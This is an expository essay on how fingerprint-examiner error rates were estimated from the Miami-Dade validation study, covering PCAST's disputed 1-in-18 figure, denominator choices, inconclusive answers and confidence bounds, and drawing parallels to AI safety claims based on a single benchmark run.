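# What a single validation study can support: fingerprint error rates in court and AI safety certification from one benchmark run

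## Error rates, and the people who must rely on them

Fingerprint examiners compare marks from crime scenes with the prints of known people, and juries convict partly on what the examiners conclude. In 2014 the Miami-Dade Police Department completed a study of how often examiners make mistakes. Two years later the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed telling jurors that, based on the study, false identifications could be as frequent as 1 in 18. Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann (2018) objected in *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination* that the calculation behind this figure was wrong and that examiners in the study had erred far less often.

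People who buy, regulate or use AI systems face a similar problem. A developer or outside tester runs a system once through a fixed set of test items and sees few or no failures, and people who were not there then rely on the statement that the system is safe. The fingerprint dispute is a useful guide to how much they can learn from one such test, because its documents are public and its numbers are small enough to check by hand.

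### How an examiner compares two prints

A latent print is a fingerprint or palm print that someone leaves by accident, and it is usually partial or smudged. A known print is recorded on purpose, with ink or a scanner, for instance after an arrest. Known prints also vary in quality, but latent prints are much poorer. By one estimate, the average latent print holds only about 22 percent of what a known print does.

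That estimate came up in the case of Robert Baines, whose thumb, according to the prosecution, had left a print on an ammunition magazine in a bag with two pistols. Judge Holloway (2009), in *United States of America v. Robert Abdul Baines*, described the procedure that examiners use, which they call ACE-V after its four stages:

- **Analysis.** The examiner studies the latent print and the known print separately and judges whether each holds enough detail to go on with. Detail comes at three levels: the overall flow of the ridges (arch, loop or whorl), the path of single ridges, with the points where a ridge ends or forks, and fine features such as sweat pores. The overall flow can rule a person out but is never enough for an identification.
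- **Comparison.** The examiner puts the two prints side by side and looks for similarities and for reasons to exclude the known print.
- **Evaluation.** The examiner reaches a conclusion.
- **Verification.** A second examiner looks at the same prints.

If the latent print passes the analysis stage, the examiner can give one of three answers: identification (the two prints came from the same source), exclusion (they came from different sources), or inconclusive (the comparison supports neither conclusion).

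Examiners have no fixed rule for how much agreement is enough. Some look for a set number of relatively rare features, perhaps eight or twelve, while others use no set number. Agent Meagher, an FBI fingerprint specialist, testified in the Baines case that the examiner must find no discrepancy between the prints, but this turned out to allow discrepancies that the examiner thinks have a plausible explanation. The state examiner identified Baines on eleven points of agreement, though he could not tell the latent print's basic pattern because its left side was missing. He then gave his marked copies and notes to the colleague who verified the result, and admitted that the verification was not an independent identification. PCAST found that in many laboratories the verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion and checks only identifications.

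### Two rates, and what to divide by

Because fingerprint comparison depends so much on judgement, measuring how well it works means counting examiners' right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical test, examiners make 2,000 comparisons, half between prints from different sources and half between prints from the same source.

| Examiner's answer | Different sources | Same source |
| --- | --- | --- |
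| Identification | 4 | 720 |
| Exclusion | 796 | 80 |
| Inconclusive | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of comparisons with a wrong source that end in an identification. Here it is 0.4 percent (4 in 1,000) if inconclusive answers are included in the denominator and 0.5 percent (4 in 800) if they are excluded. Sensitivity is the share of comparisons with the true source that end in an identification. It is 72 percent with inconclusive answers included and 90 percent without them. Both rates matter, because an examiner who never identified anyone would have a false positive rate of zero but would miss every true match.

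The choice of denominator makes little difference to the false positive rate in this table, but it can make a large one. PCAST gave the extreme example of 1,000 tests that yield 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false positives. The false positive rate is then 1 percent of all examinations but 100 percent of conclusive ones. PCAST preferred to give jurors the rate for conclusive examinations, because the evidence against a defendant will typically be a conclusive answer. Readers need to know how a study treated inconclusive answers to interpret its false positive rate.

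"Error" also has a narrower meaning in court than in science. Lawyers tend to take it to mean that somebody was at fault. In statistics, it also includes false matches made when an examiner did everything properly but two prints from different people looked alike. A false positive rate includes both kinds, and a false match harms the defendant no less when nobody was at fault.

### Why casework cannot supply an error rate

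To count false positives, researchers have to know which prints came from different sources. In casework, nobody knows the true source. In a black-box study, researchers give examiners samples whose true source is known and count the errors, without studying how the examiners decide. In a study that the FBI Laboratory and its collaborators published in 2011, for example, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744.

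Before there were such studies, courts heard error rates based on known mistakes. In the Baines case Meagher, whom PCAST describes as a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit, testified that the FBI had made about one erroneous identification every 11 years. It made about a million identifications a year, so the known error rate was one in 11 million. He said the method itself had an error rate of zero, because he attributed mistakes to the individuals who made them. The defence answered that a method so dependent on human judgement cannot be separated from the people who use it. On cross-examination, Meagher said that the FBI had no statistics for calculating its analysts' error rates.

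PCAST called the fallacy obvious because Meagher had assumed, without evidence, that every error had come to light. If only one false identification in 1,000 ever surfaces, the single known error would mean 1,000 errors in total and a rate of 1 in 11,000. If one in 10,000 surfaces, the rate is 1 in 1,100. The FBI's count could not show which of these was right. Even a complete count of errors, divided by 11 million, would not have given a false positive rate, because the 11 million were identifications, not comparisons with a wrong source.

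Holloway gave two good reasons to think that many errors stay hidden: defence lawyers can rarely afford an independent expert, and the legal system makes review difficult after a conviction. The FBI wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombing to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Spanish authorities had examined the same print and disagreed, but few defendants have a foreign police force checking the examiner's work.

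The appeals court nevertheless called the known error rate "impressively low" and held that it strongly supported admitting the evidence. In fairness, the defence had not challenged the number. But the court had granted that errors might never have come to light. A count of discovered errors gives at best a minimum rate, so the court could not rely on it without some idea of how high the true rate might be.

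Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, reports that the Midwestern Association of Forensic Scientists defended examiners' experience and daily observation as part of a scientific measure of reliability. PCAST's report already contained what seems to be the right reply, which is that examiners do not usually find out the true answer in casework, so they do not learn from a long career how often they have been wrong.

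### What jurors believe and what judges must ask

Jurors are badly placed to correct any of this. They can judge for themselves whether two halves of a torn ransom note fit together, but if an expert tells them that two DNA samples both have a stretch of a certain gene 174 units long, they cannot know whether to be impressed. PCAST notes that they should not be, since more than 99.9 percent of people have a fragment of that length. In an online experiment that PCAST cites, mock jurors guessed that a qualified examiner would wrongly match two people's fingerprints about once in 5.5 million comparisons. According to PCAST, the FBI's own studies suggest a rate of around one in several hundred.

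People also assume that the testing has been thorough. Koehler presented 322 Americans eligible for jury service with three false statements. One was that decades of test data provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods used in court. Nearly two thirds of the participants believed all three statements.

US law therefore makes the judge a gatekeeper. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for a trial judge to consider before letting a jury hear scientific testimony. One is the method's "known or potential" rate of error. The others are whether anyone has tested the method, peer review and publication, standards that control its use, and general acceptance among experts. Koehler finds the list sensible but vague. It is certainly vague about error rates; the judges in the Baines appeal knew of no attempt to specify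 the highest acceptable rate.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now governs the decision. Under the text in force since December 2023, the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that offers an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. In a note written with forensic science particularly in mind, the rule's drafting committee said that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of the known or potential error rate, drawn where appropriate from studies of how often the method gives accurate results. The committee also said that experts whose method is subjective should avoid claims of absolute certainty. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an account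 of how the change came about, gives testimony about a "zero rate of error" as an example of what the note is meant to stop. Meagher had used almost the same words in his testimony in the Baines case.

Neither the rule nor the note explains how to get from the errors in a study to the error rate of a method. PCAST tried to solve part of this problem by defining two terms. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in a particular case has applied it reliably to the evidence. PCAST meant the terms to correspond to the rule's last two requirements. The FBI complained that PCAST had created its own criteria for scientific validity, but Koehler thinks the demand for such studies applies to every science.

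### Three claims that one test can seem to support

For AI systems, the corresponding test is a benchmark run, which scores one system once, in one configuration, on a fixed set of test items. A safety certificate is a statement that an AI system meets a safety standard. The people who rely on it did not run the test, so they are in much the same position as jurors. Whatever certification rules apply, they see a conclusion, perhaps with a number attached, and have little means of checking how anyone reached it.

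It helps to separate three claims that such a number might express.

The most modest claim only reports what happened in the test. In the imaginary study above, examiners made 4 false identifications in 1,000 comparisons of prints from different sources. Likewise, an AI system might have given no unsafe answers to 500 test prompts. Such reports can be wrong if the people counting disagree about what an error is or which answers to include in the total, but they involve no prediction.

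A claim about general performance also covers examiners and prints outside the study, or prompts outside the benchmark. To support it, one must allow for chance and have some reason to think that the tested cases resemble the untested ones. *Daubert*'s "rate of error" is such a claim, and so is the statement that an AI system is safe.

A juror wants to know how likely it is that this identification of this defendant is wrong, and a user wants to know the same about the answer on the screen. Neither could learn this from a general error rate, even one measured perfectly. PCAST notes that a false identification may be more likely when the latent print is poor, and the examiner's skill also matters.

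The mix of cases also affects how often an identification is wrong. In the table, 4 of the 724 identifications are wrong, or 1 in 181. If police sent examiners the same 1,000 comparisons with a wrong source but only 10 with the true one, and the false positive rate stayed at 0.4 percent, examiners would make about 7 correct identifications and the same 4 false ones. More than a third of the people they identified would not have left the print.

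## How the Miami-Dade study produced its error rate

Examiners in the Miami-Dade study made 42 wrong identifications. Nobody disputes that count, but people working from the same results have calculated false positive rates ranging from 0.19 percent to 4.2 percent, because they disagree about which decisions to divide by and which of the 42 errors to include.

### What the examiners did

In *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) set out to evaluate the reliability of latent print examiners and "to determine various error rates" for their decisions. They built on a pilot study of six examiners in Minnesota and wanted many more participants and laboratories. Cerchiai, a latent print examiner, said in a video for the National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, that the hardest part was that the team were not dedicated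 researchers. PCAST later counted the study as one of only two properly designed to measure the accuracy of latent print examination.

Thirteen volunteers left the latent prints on plastic, tile, metal and glass. The researchers mainly chose people whose prints were not in any known database outside Miami-Dade County, so that participants could not look up the answers. The researchers picked 320 prints of varying quality from 2,711. Three certified examiners then scored each print from 0 to 21, with up to 14 points for ridge endings, forks and dots, up to five for groups of such features, and up to two for clarity. The researchers used these scores to narrow the 320 prints to 160, then drew the final 80 at random. Twenty fell in the hardest third of the scale, 30 in the middle third and 30 in the easiest.

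In the first round, the researchers mailed packets to 140 examiners, and 109 sent back answers. Each packet held 40 latent prints and the finger and palm prints of ten known people. The researchers told examiners which three of the ten to compare with each latent print. For the second round, they split another 40 latent prints into two sets of 20 and sent each examiner one set; 88 replied. (A third round tested verification.) Over the two rounds, 56 of the 80 latent prints came from one of the three people named for comparison, and the other 24 came from someone else.

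Examiners could give the usual three answers. An exclusion covered all three people, and an identification had to name a particular finger or palm as well as a person. Ausdemore and colleagues point out that an examiner could therefore pick the right person but the wrong finger, an error that could not occur in the FBI study because each latent print came with a single known print.

Examiners judged 5,963 times whether a print was good enough, and 1,411 times they said no. They went on to record 4,536 decisions about the source:

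| Examiner's decision | True source among the three people | True source absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct identification | 2,457 | not possible | 2,457 |
| Wrong identification, apparently clerical | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong identification, apparently genuine | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Inconclusive | 446 | 403 | 849 |
| Correct exclusion of all three people | not possible | 953 | 953 |
| Wrong exclusion of the true source | 235 | not possible | 235 |
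| Total | 3,177 | 1,359 | 4,536 |

### Errors from one column, decisions from the other

Pacheco and colleagues put the false positive rate at 3.0 percent, or 4.2 percent without inconclusive answers. They sorted the decisions into "same source" and "different source" and counted all 42 wrong identifications as "different source". In a sense this was right, because a latent print and a wrongly identified known print do come from different sources. But in 39 of the 42 cases, the true source was among the three people offered for comparison. Moving those 39 decisions to "different source" raised that category's total from 1,359 to 1,398, and 42 divided by 1,398 is 3.0 percent. Excluding the 403 inconclusive answers lowers the total to 995, and 42 divided by 995 is 4.2 percent.

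The denominator excluded the other 3,138 decisions with the true source present, although the examiner could have picked a wrong person or a wrong finger in those cases too, and did not. A decision with the true source present therefore entered the denominator only if it was a wrong identification. A hospital would make the same mistake if it counted infections on two wards, then divided by all the patients on the smaller ward plus only the infected patients on the larger one.

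A rate calculated this way hardly depends on how examiners perform when the true source is absent. If they had made no wrong identifications in that situation, the rate would still have been 39 out of 1,398, or 2.8 percent. But if the researchers had collected twice as many decisions with the true source present, and equally skilled examiners had erred in the same proportion of them, the rate would have risen to 81 out of 1,437, or 5.6 percent.

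Pacheco and colleagues nearly noticed the problem. When they broke down the decisions with the true source present by difficulty, they explained that its presence meant they could not report a false positive rate for those decisions. But they still included the 39 wrong identifications from that breakdown in the overall rate.

Readers who trusted the column headings repeated the mistake. One was the legal scholar David Kaye, whose *Remarkably Accurate* (2015) responded to an Office of Justice Programs press release, *Fingerprint Examiners Found to Have Very Low Error Rates* (2015), in which officials called the examiners "remarkably accurate". Kaye calculated rates of 3.0 and 4.2 percent from the published table and was not impressed, which was reasonable given those figures.

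PCAST also used the figure of 42 out of 995. The highest rate reasonably compatible with those counts is 5.4 percent, which is where 1 in 18 comes from. PCAST noticed that the false positive rate of 4.2 percent was about 25 times the FBI study's 0.17 percent, which was odd because the Miami-Dade study should in principle have made it easier to exclude the wrong people. The FBI study's researchers had searched a large database for known prints that resembled the latent prints, and the Miami-Dade researchers had not. The unexpectedly high rate was a good reason to recheck the arithmetic.

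The upper bound was soon quoted as the error rate itself. According to *On a “Ridiculous” Estimate of an “Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons”* (2016), the law professor Brandon Garrett told an interviewer that the White House report had noted a study showing "a one-in-18 error rate for fingerprint comparison". The fingerprint researcher Christophe Champod tweeted that this was ridiculous. Champod had a point even on PCAST's own figures, because the rate in the study was 1 in 24 and 1 in 18 was only the highest plausible value.

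### Finding a denominator that fits

The first correction came in December 2016, in the *Response to Call for Additional References* by the Friction Ridge Subcommittee of the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), a body of more than 500 practitioners and other experts who draft forensic standards. The *Response* defined the false positive rate as the number of false positives divided by the number of opportunities to make one. Every Miami-Dade decision was such an opportunity, because at least two of the three people were not the source. The subcommittee left out the 849 inconclusive answers and divided the 42 false positives by the remaining 3,687 decisions, which gave a rate of 1.1 percent, with an upper bound of 1.5 percent. Ausdemore and colleagues also calculated the rate with inconclusive answers included, and got 42 out of 4,536, or 0.9 percent.

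These rates at least include successes from the same situations as the failures, but they average over two situations in which examiners behaved very differently. Wrong identifications made up 1.2 percent of decisions (39 of 3,177) when the true source was present and 0.2 percent (3 of 1,359) when it was absent.

The low figure, 0.2 percent, seems more relevant to a defendant who did not leave the print, because when police send an examiner an innocent suspect's prints, they usually haven't included the true source's. Even 0.2 percent may be too high for a case with one suspect, because each Miami-Dade examiner had three wrong people to choose from. If each of the three was equally likely to be falsely matched, the rate per person would be about 0.07 percent. This difference matters when comparing the result with the FBI study, which used single pairs.

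The choice of denominator greatly affects the strength of an identification as evidence. Kaye measured that strength with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often examiners declare a match when the prints share a source than when they do not. Using the published table, Kaye divided 78.3 percent by 3.0 percent and got 26. If the other evidence had led a juror to see a 1 percent chance that the defendant left the print, a match would raise that chance to about 21 percent. (Kaye wrote 26 percent, but 0.26 is the odds, not the probability.) Moving the 39 misplaced errors back to their own column changes the ratio to 77.3 percent divided by 0.22 percent, or about 350, and the same juror should then see a chance of about 78 percent. The new ratio is very rough because it depends on three errors, but 26 was clearly far too low for these examiners and these prints.

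### The wrong finger of the right person

Pacheco and colleagues suspected that 35 of the 42 wrong identifications were clerical errors, though they could not be certain. In their main examples, the examiner chose the right person but wrote down the wrong finger or palm, such as the left index finger instead of the right.

The other seven looked like genuine misidentifications, made by four examiners on four latent prints. Three examiners attributed one of these prints, left by finger 8 of person C, to finger 6 of person J. The comparison was evidently hard, since 26 examiners wrongly excluded person C and 11 were inconclusive, while 57 identified the print correctly.

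There is some reason to believe that most of the 35 errors were slips. An examiner comparing a print with the fingers of three people has 30 fingers to choose from. If one is the true source, the other 29 are wrong, and nine of those belong to the right person. If chance resemblances between fingers had caused all 39 errors made with the true source present, about 12 would have pointed to a finger of the right person, ignoring palms. The actual number seems to have been far higher.

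Slips are not the only possible explanation. Ausdemore and colleagues suggest that some people may have very similar patterns across their ten fingers. When the researchers later showed examiners 16 of their own wrong identifications, without telling them whose they were, they still agreed with five. Examiners should catch a slip on a second look, although those five may have been among the seven that looked genuine.

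PCAST would not remove the 35 errors from its main figure. It argued that researchers must specify a validation study's design and analysis in advance and not change them after seeing the results, as the US drug regulator requires in clinical trials. Otherwise, researchers can decide which errors count once they know how many there are.

Classifying errors as clerical can greatly change an error rate, as an earlier study that Pacheco and colleagues describe shows. In training exercises published in 2006, 92 examiners with more than a year's experience made 5,861 identifications, of which 61 were wrong. That study's researchers judged 59 of the 61 to be clerical and reported an error rate of 0.034 percent for the remaining two. Counting all 61 would have given a rate of about 1 percent. So the Miami-Dade researchers knew that clerical errors were likely to come up, and they could have written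 a rule for them beforehand. But their list of definitions has no entry for clerical errors, and they define the term only when discussing their results. To their credit, they kept all 42 errors in their headline rates.

PCAST also calculated the rate without the 35 errors and got 7 out of 960, or 0.7 percent, with an upper bound of 1.4 percent (1 in 73). Removing those errors does not correct the denominator, because the 960 consists of the 953 correct exclusions and the seven remaining errors, four of which still come from decisions with the true source present. Using its own denominator, the OSAC subcommittee got 7 out of 3,687, or 0.19 percent.

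Ausdemore and colleagues decline to guess what caused the 35 errors, but they count them as errors because the examiners reported wrong conclusions. They argue that naming the wrong finger of the right person is a different kind of error from naming the wrong person, so the two need separate rates. They cite Koehler's remark that "not all false positive errors are equal". They still say they are "deeply concerned" that there were so many wrong-finger errors, and they want better training and procedures if the cause turns out to be more than clerical.

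Sorting errors by the person the examiner named conflicts with PCAST's rule less than it might seem to. The rule bars researchers from deleting errors based on a guess about what the examiner meant to write. Sorting requires no such guess because the answer sheets record whom the examiner named. It is still a choice made after seeing the results, but readers who object can add the two groups back together. The distinction also matters in court because picking the wrong finger of the right person does not usually implicate an innocent person.

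Ausdemore and colleagues treat all 35 errors as cases in which the examiner named the correct person but the wrong finger. The published counts may not support this, because Pacheco and colleagues also allowed for the reverse slip, in which an examiner wrote down the correct finger but the wrong person, and did not report how many such cases there were. If there were any, examiners named the wrong person more than seven times, and an innocent person named through a clerical error is still in trouble. Someone with access to the answer sheets could settle the matter by counting these cases.

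### When to count inconclusive answers

These are the competing rates, from highest to lowest:

| Errors included | Inconclusive answers | Calculation | Rate | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 42 | Left out | 42 / 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| All 42 | Included | 42 / 1,398 | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| All 42 | Left out | 42 / 3,687 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| All 42 | Included | 42 / 4,536 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
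| Only the 7 that looked genuine | Left out | 7 / 960 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Only the 7 that looked genuine | Left out | 7 / 3,687 | 0.19% | 0.39% |

The calculations that divide by 995, 1,398 or 960 all have the mismatch between errors and decisions. In this study, the mismatch affects the error rate far more than the treatment of inconclusive answers does. Excluding those answers raises the rate only from 3.0 to 4.2 percent or from 0.9 to 1.1 percent. In PCAST's hypothetical study, which has 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false positives, excluding the inconclusive answers raises the rate from 1 to 100 percent.

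Both of those figures are correct, but they measure different things. An innocent person whose prints are about to go to the examiner wants to know the chance of a false identification. An inconclusive answer is one way to avoid that outcome, so inconclusive answers belong in the denominator, and the chance is 1 percent. A juror hears the evidence only after the examiner has reached a conclusion, so the relevant rate for a juror is the one PCAST prefers, 100 percent.

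PCAST prefers counting only conclusive answers, which also means that examiners cannot lower their measured error rate simply by declining to answer. Declining to answer is a real concern when examiners know they are being tested. In the Miami-Dade study, they answered "inconclusive" in 14 percent of decisions when the true source was present and in 30 percent when it was absent.

But leaving out inconclusive answers also changes the mix of prints. When the true source was absent, 88 of the 129 decisions on the hardest latent prints were inconclusive, and none was a wrong identification. On the easiest prints, only 97 of 610 decisions were inconclusive, and all three wrong identifications occurred there. A rate for conclusive answers therefore mostly describes the easier prints, and a juror may learn rather little from it about a smudged print that most examiners would have called inconclusive.

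Ausdemore and colleagues note that the subcommittee left out inconclusive answers without explaining why. The safest course is to publish the number of wrong identifications, exclusions and inconclusive answers separately for cases with and without the true source, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Pacheco and colleagues published these counts in a table a few pages after the one with the misleading columns, and nobody outside the study could have found the mistake without it.

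None of these rates includes the 1,411 times an examiner rejected a latent print at the start. Leaving them out is reasonable for a juror's purposes, because a print that an examiner considers useless for identification will not produce an identification in court. But it makes the rates depend on how readily examiners reject poor prints.

### Why no single rate fits

Ausdemore and colleagues tested the proposed rates by simulating the study 1,000 times for each set of rates. In each simulation, they divided the 80 latent prints at random between the two rounds. They used the real completion figures to draw how many prints each examiner answered and how many each judged good enough, then drew every decision at random according to the rates being tested. They compared the number of wrong identifications in the simulations with the number in the real study.

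| Assumed false positive rate | Errors with true source present (actual: 39) | Errors with true source absent (actual: 3) | All errors (actual: 42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0% | 76 to 116 | 27 to 54 | 109 to 157 |
| 1.1% | 24 to 47 | 7 to 23 | 39 to 65 |
| 0.9% | 19 to 40 | 5 to 19 | 29 to 54 |

With a true rate of 3.0 percent, examiners made between 109 and 157 wrong identifications in 95 percent of the simulated studies. In the actual study, they made 42. Multiplication gives a similar expected number, since 3.0 percent of 4,536 is 136. If the 3.0 percent applied only to decisions with the true source absent, there should still have been at least 27 errors among those decisions, by the same 95 percent standard, but there were three. Ausdemore and colleagues did not simulate 4.2 or 5.4 percent, because 3.0 percent was already much too high.

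The model makes four assumptions:

- Each latent print was equally likely to end up in either round.
- All examiners perform equally well.
- All latent prints are equally likely to be good enough for comparison.
- All latent prints are equally likely to lead to an error.

Ausdemore and colleagues had no reason to doubt the assumption about the rounds, but they concede that the others are unrealistic. The Miami-Dade researchers had deliberately chosen prints of different quality, and every previous study suggests that examiners differ. The 42 errors in their study were also unevenly spread. They came from 28 of the 109 examiners, one of whom made five, and involved 21 of the 80 latent prints.

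When Ausdemore and colleagues fed the model the rates that examiners had actually shown, it produced a table very similar to the real one. This supports the model less than it seems to, because a model that starts from the observed averages will tend to return them. The match also does not show how much the results of real studies would vary. If some examiners and some prints are much more prone to error than others, real results would vary more than simulated ones, and the ranges in the table are too narrow. Still, the case against a rate of 3.0 percent looks safe, because the ranges would have to be about four times as wide before 42 errors became compatible with it.

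The case against the lower rates is weaker. Both 1.1 and 0.9 percent fit the total of 42 errors well, but they predict at least five errors with the true source absent, and there were three. Wider ranges might well include three. Still, at 0.9 percent, the number of errors was near the top of the predicted range with the true source present and below the bottom with it absent, which suggests that one rate does not describe both situations. A single rate of inconclusive answers fits even worse. If examiners had been equally likely to answer "inconclusive" in both situations, they would have given about 597 such answers with the true source present and 256 with it absent. They actually gave 446 and 403.

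Ausdemore and colleagues therefore propose two ways of splitting the false positive rate in two. Their estimates come from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, and the figures in brackets are the upper ends of their 95 percent intervals:

- **By situation:** 1.2 percent (1.7) when the true source is present and 0.2 percent (0.6) when it is absent.
- **By kind of error:** 0.7 percent (1.1) for naming the wrong finger of the right person and 0.2 percent (0.3) for naming the wrong person.

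Even the highest of these figures, 1.7 percent, is less than a third of PCAST's 5.4 percent.

Examiners made more false identifications when the true source's prints were present than when they were absent, which Ausdemore and colleagues find counterintuitive. Separating the errors by kind helps explain this, because an examiner can choose the wrong finger of the right person only if that person's prints are there. Without the 35 apparent cases of this error, the gap largely disappears. Examiners named the wrong person in 4 of 3,177 decisions with the true source present and in 3 of 1,359 with it absent, which is not a statistically significant difference.

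The estimate of 0.7 percent for the wrong finger needs correcting, however, because it appears to come from dividing 35 such errors by all 4,536 decisions. In 1,359 of those, the right person's fingers were not available, so the error was impossible. Dividing by the remaining 3,177 gives 1.1 percent. This is a milder version of the mistake that Ausdemore and colleagues found in the original study.

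The study's estimate of how often examiners named the wrong person does not have this problem, because they could make that error in every decision. It is probably the study's most useful number for a court, provided that the 35 apparent clerical errors really did point to the right person. But it rests on seven errors by four examiners, and only three of those errors happened when the true source was absent.

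## What a small number of tests can rule out

In the Miami-Dade study, examiners made three false positive errors in 1,359 decisions when the true source was absent, a rate of 0.2 percent. A repeat of the study with equally good examiners might easily have produced one error or six. The observed rate is still the best single estimate, but people who rely on the study also need to know how much higher the true rate could plausibly be. Statisticians estimate this with an upper confidence bound, which accounts only for chance.

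### From a clean result to a bound

The calculation is easiest to follow when a test records no failures. Suppose an examiner errs in 3 percent of comparisons, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance of getting one comparison right is 0.97, two in a row is 0.97 × 0.97, and 100 in a row is 0.97 to the 100th power, or 4.8 percent. A run of 100 right answers would be unremarkable for an examiner who errs 1 percent of the time (a 37 percent chance) but very unlikely for one who errs 5 percent of the time (a 0.6 percent chance).

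So a clean result on 100 comparisons counts heavily against an error rate of 5 percent and hardly at all against 1 percent. The line between them has to go somewhere, and by convention it goes at the rate that would produce a clean result 5 percent of the time. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent tests, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound:

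p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A good shortcut is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests, all without failure | Upper bound | As a fraction | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 1 in 4 | 30% |
| 25 | 11% | 1 in 9 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 in 34 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 1 in 174 | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1 in 701 | 0.14% |

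Halving the bound takes about twice as many tests, and no number of tests brings it to zero.

The usual textbook method, which adds and subtracts a margin of error, does not work when a test records no errors. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of a manual for US judges, give the example of toolmark examiners who judged 45 pairs of cartridges from different guns and got every pair right. The textbook margin depends on how much the results vary, and these did not vary, so it comes out as zero. That cannot be right, because examiners who sometimes err could still get 45 pairs right. Kaye and Stern arrive at a range of 0 to 6.5 percent for the error rate, which they call very conservative.

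When a study does contain errors, the bound is the error rate at which a study would produce that few errors or fewer only 5 percent of the time. PCAST's figure of 1 in 18 came from 42 errors in 995 decisions. At a true rate of 5.4 percent, examiners would average about 54 errors in 995 decisions and make 42 or fewer in about one study in 20. The same method applied to three errors in 1,359 decisions, with inconclusive answers included, gives a bound of 0.57 percent. An AI system that completes 520 test prompts without a failure has the same bound.

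Several formulas for this bound are accepted. PCAST used the one above, but listed three others that give between 1.9 and 3.2 percent for 100 tests with no errors, and said an expert could properly report any of them to a jury. This seems too permissive for small studies, because an expert who picked the formula after seeing the result could lower the bound by more than a third.

### Whether jurors should hear the bound

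PCAST wanted jurors to hear the upper bound because a small study can miss errors by luck. If a method made no errors in 100 tests, telling a jury that its error rate was zero would be misleading, and the expert should say that the rate could be as high as 1 in 33. PCAST chose a one-sided bound because it was worried about understating the false positive rate, not overstating it. PCAST later wrote in an addendum that the acceptable error rate depends on the context.

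PCAST did set one fixed limit, writing that a reliable method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes at least 59 independent tests without an error. In the Miami-Dade study, the observed rate of 4.2 percent was below the limit, but PCAST's upper confidence bound of 5.4 percent was above it. PCAST still judged fingerprint comparison to be foundationally valid, so it evidently did not require the upper bound to be below 5 percent.

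David Kaye objected to giving jurors the bound instead of the estimate. The bound is one end of a plausible range, and a juror who hears only that number may well take it for the most likely value. PCAST's summary of its findings was inconsistent. It gave both numbers for firearms, an estimate of 1 in 66 and a bound of 1 in 46, but only the bounds for fingerprints, 1 in 306 for the FBI study and 1 in 18 for Miami-Dade.

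Kaye preferred to report both ends of the range. For three errors in 1,359 decisions, the two-sided 95 percent interval runs from about 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 155, a 14-fold difference. He conceded that jurors might fix on the low rate if they heard it first, so he suggested starting with the high one. PCAST had a good reason to stress the high end, since a false identification can convict an innocent person, but that doesn't justify leaving out the observed rate.

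Kaye also thought that PCAST had misinterpreted the 5 percent. PCAST wrote that there is "a 5 percent chance the true value exceeds the bound", but the calculation assumes an error rate and gives the chance of the result. Working out the chance of an error rate from the result also requires some idea of which error rates were likely beforehand.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 forensic methods have an error rate of 4 percent, the other ten have a rate of 0.1 percent, and laboratories test each method 100 times. On average, about 1.5 of the 90 poor methods and nine of the ten good ones will make no errors in these tests. About one in seven of the methods that made no errors will have a true error rate above the 3.0 percent bound, nearly three times as many as PCAST's wording implies.

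Kaye also points out that a confidence bound covers only sampling error, and Kaye and Stern warn that a larger sample doesn't protect against bias. This matters most for the Miami-Dade study, because no confidence bound could have corrected the mismatch between errors and decisions behind the 1 in 18 figure. If the researchers had collected twice as much data and counted it the same way, they would have found 84 errors in 1,990 decisions. The range would have been narrower, with an upper bound of 5.0 percent, but the error rate would still have been wrong.

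### When the tests are not independent

In PCAST's example of 100 tests, the bound is 3.0 percent "if the tests are independent". The tests in the Miami-Dade study were not independent, because the 1,359 decisions with the true source absent concerned only 24 latent prints, or about 57 decisions per print. A print that happened to look like a finger of someone in the packet could mislead many examiners, as one print misled three examiners in the other part of the study.

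Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of decisions per print and ρ measures how much more alike two decisions about the same print are than decisions about different prints. ρ is 0 if decisions about the same print are no more alike, and 1 if everyone who looks at a print gives the same answer. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent decisions that would carry as much information.

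| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,359 |
| 0.02 | 2.1 | about 640 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | about 210 |
| 1 | 57 | 24 |

Nobody has measured ρ for these decisions, and three errors are too few to estimate it well, so the value of 0.02 is only an illustration. Even a value this small removes more than half of the information, because it applies to every pair of decisions about the same print. The upper bound rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 0.8 percent.

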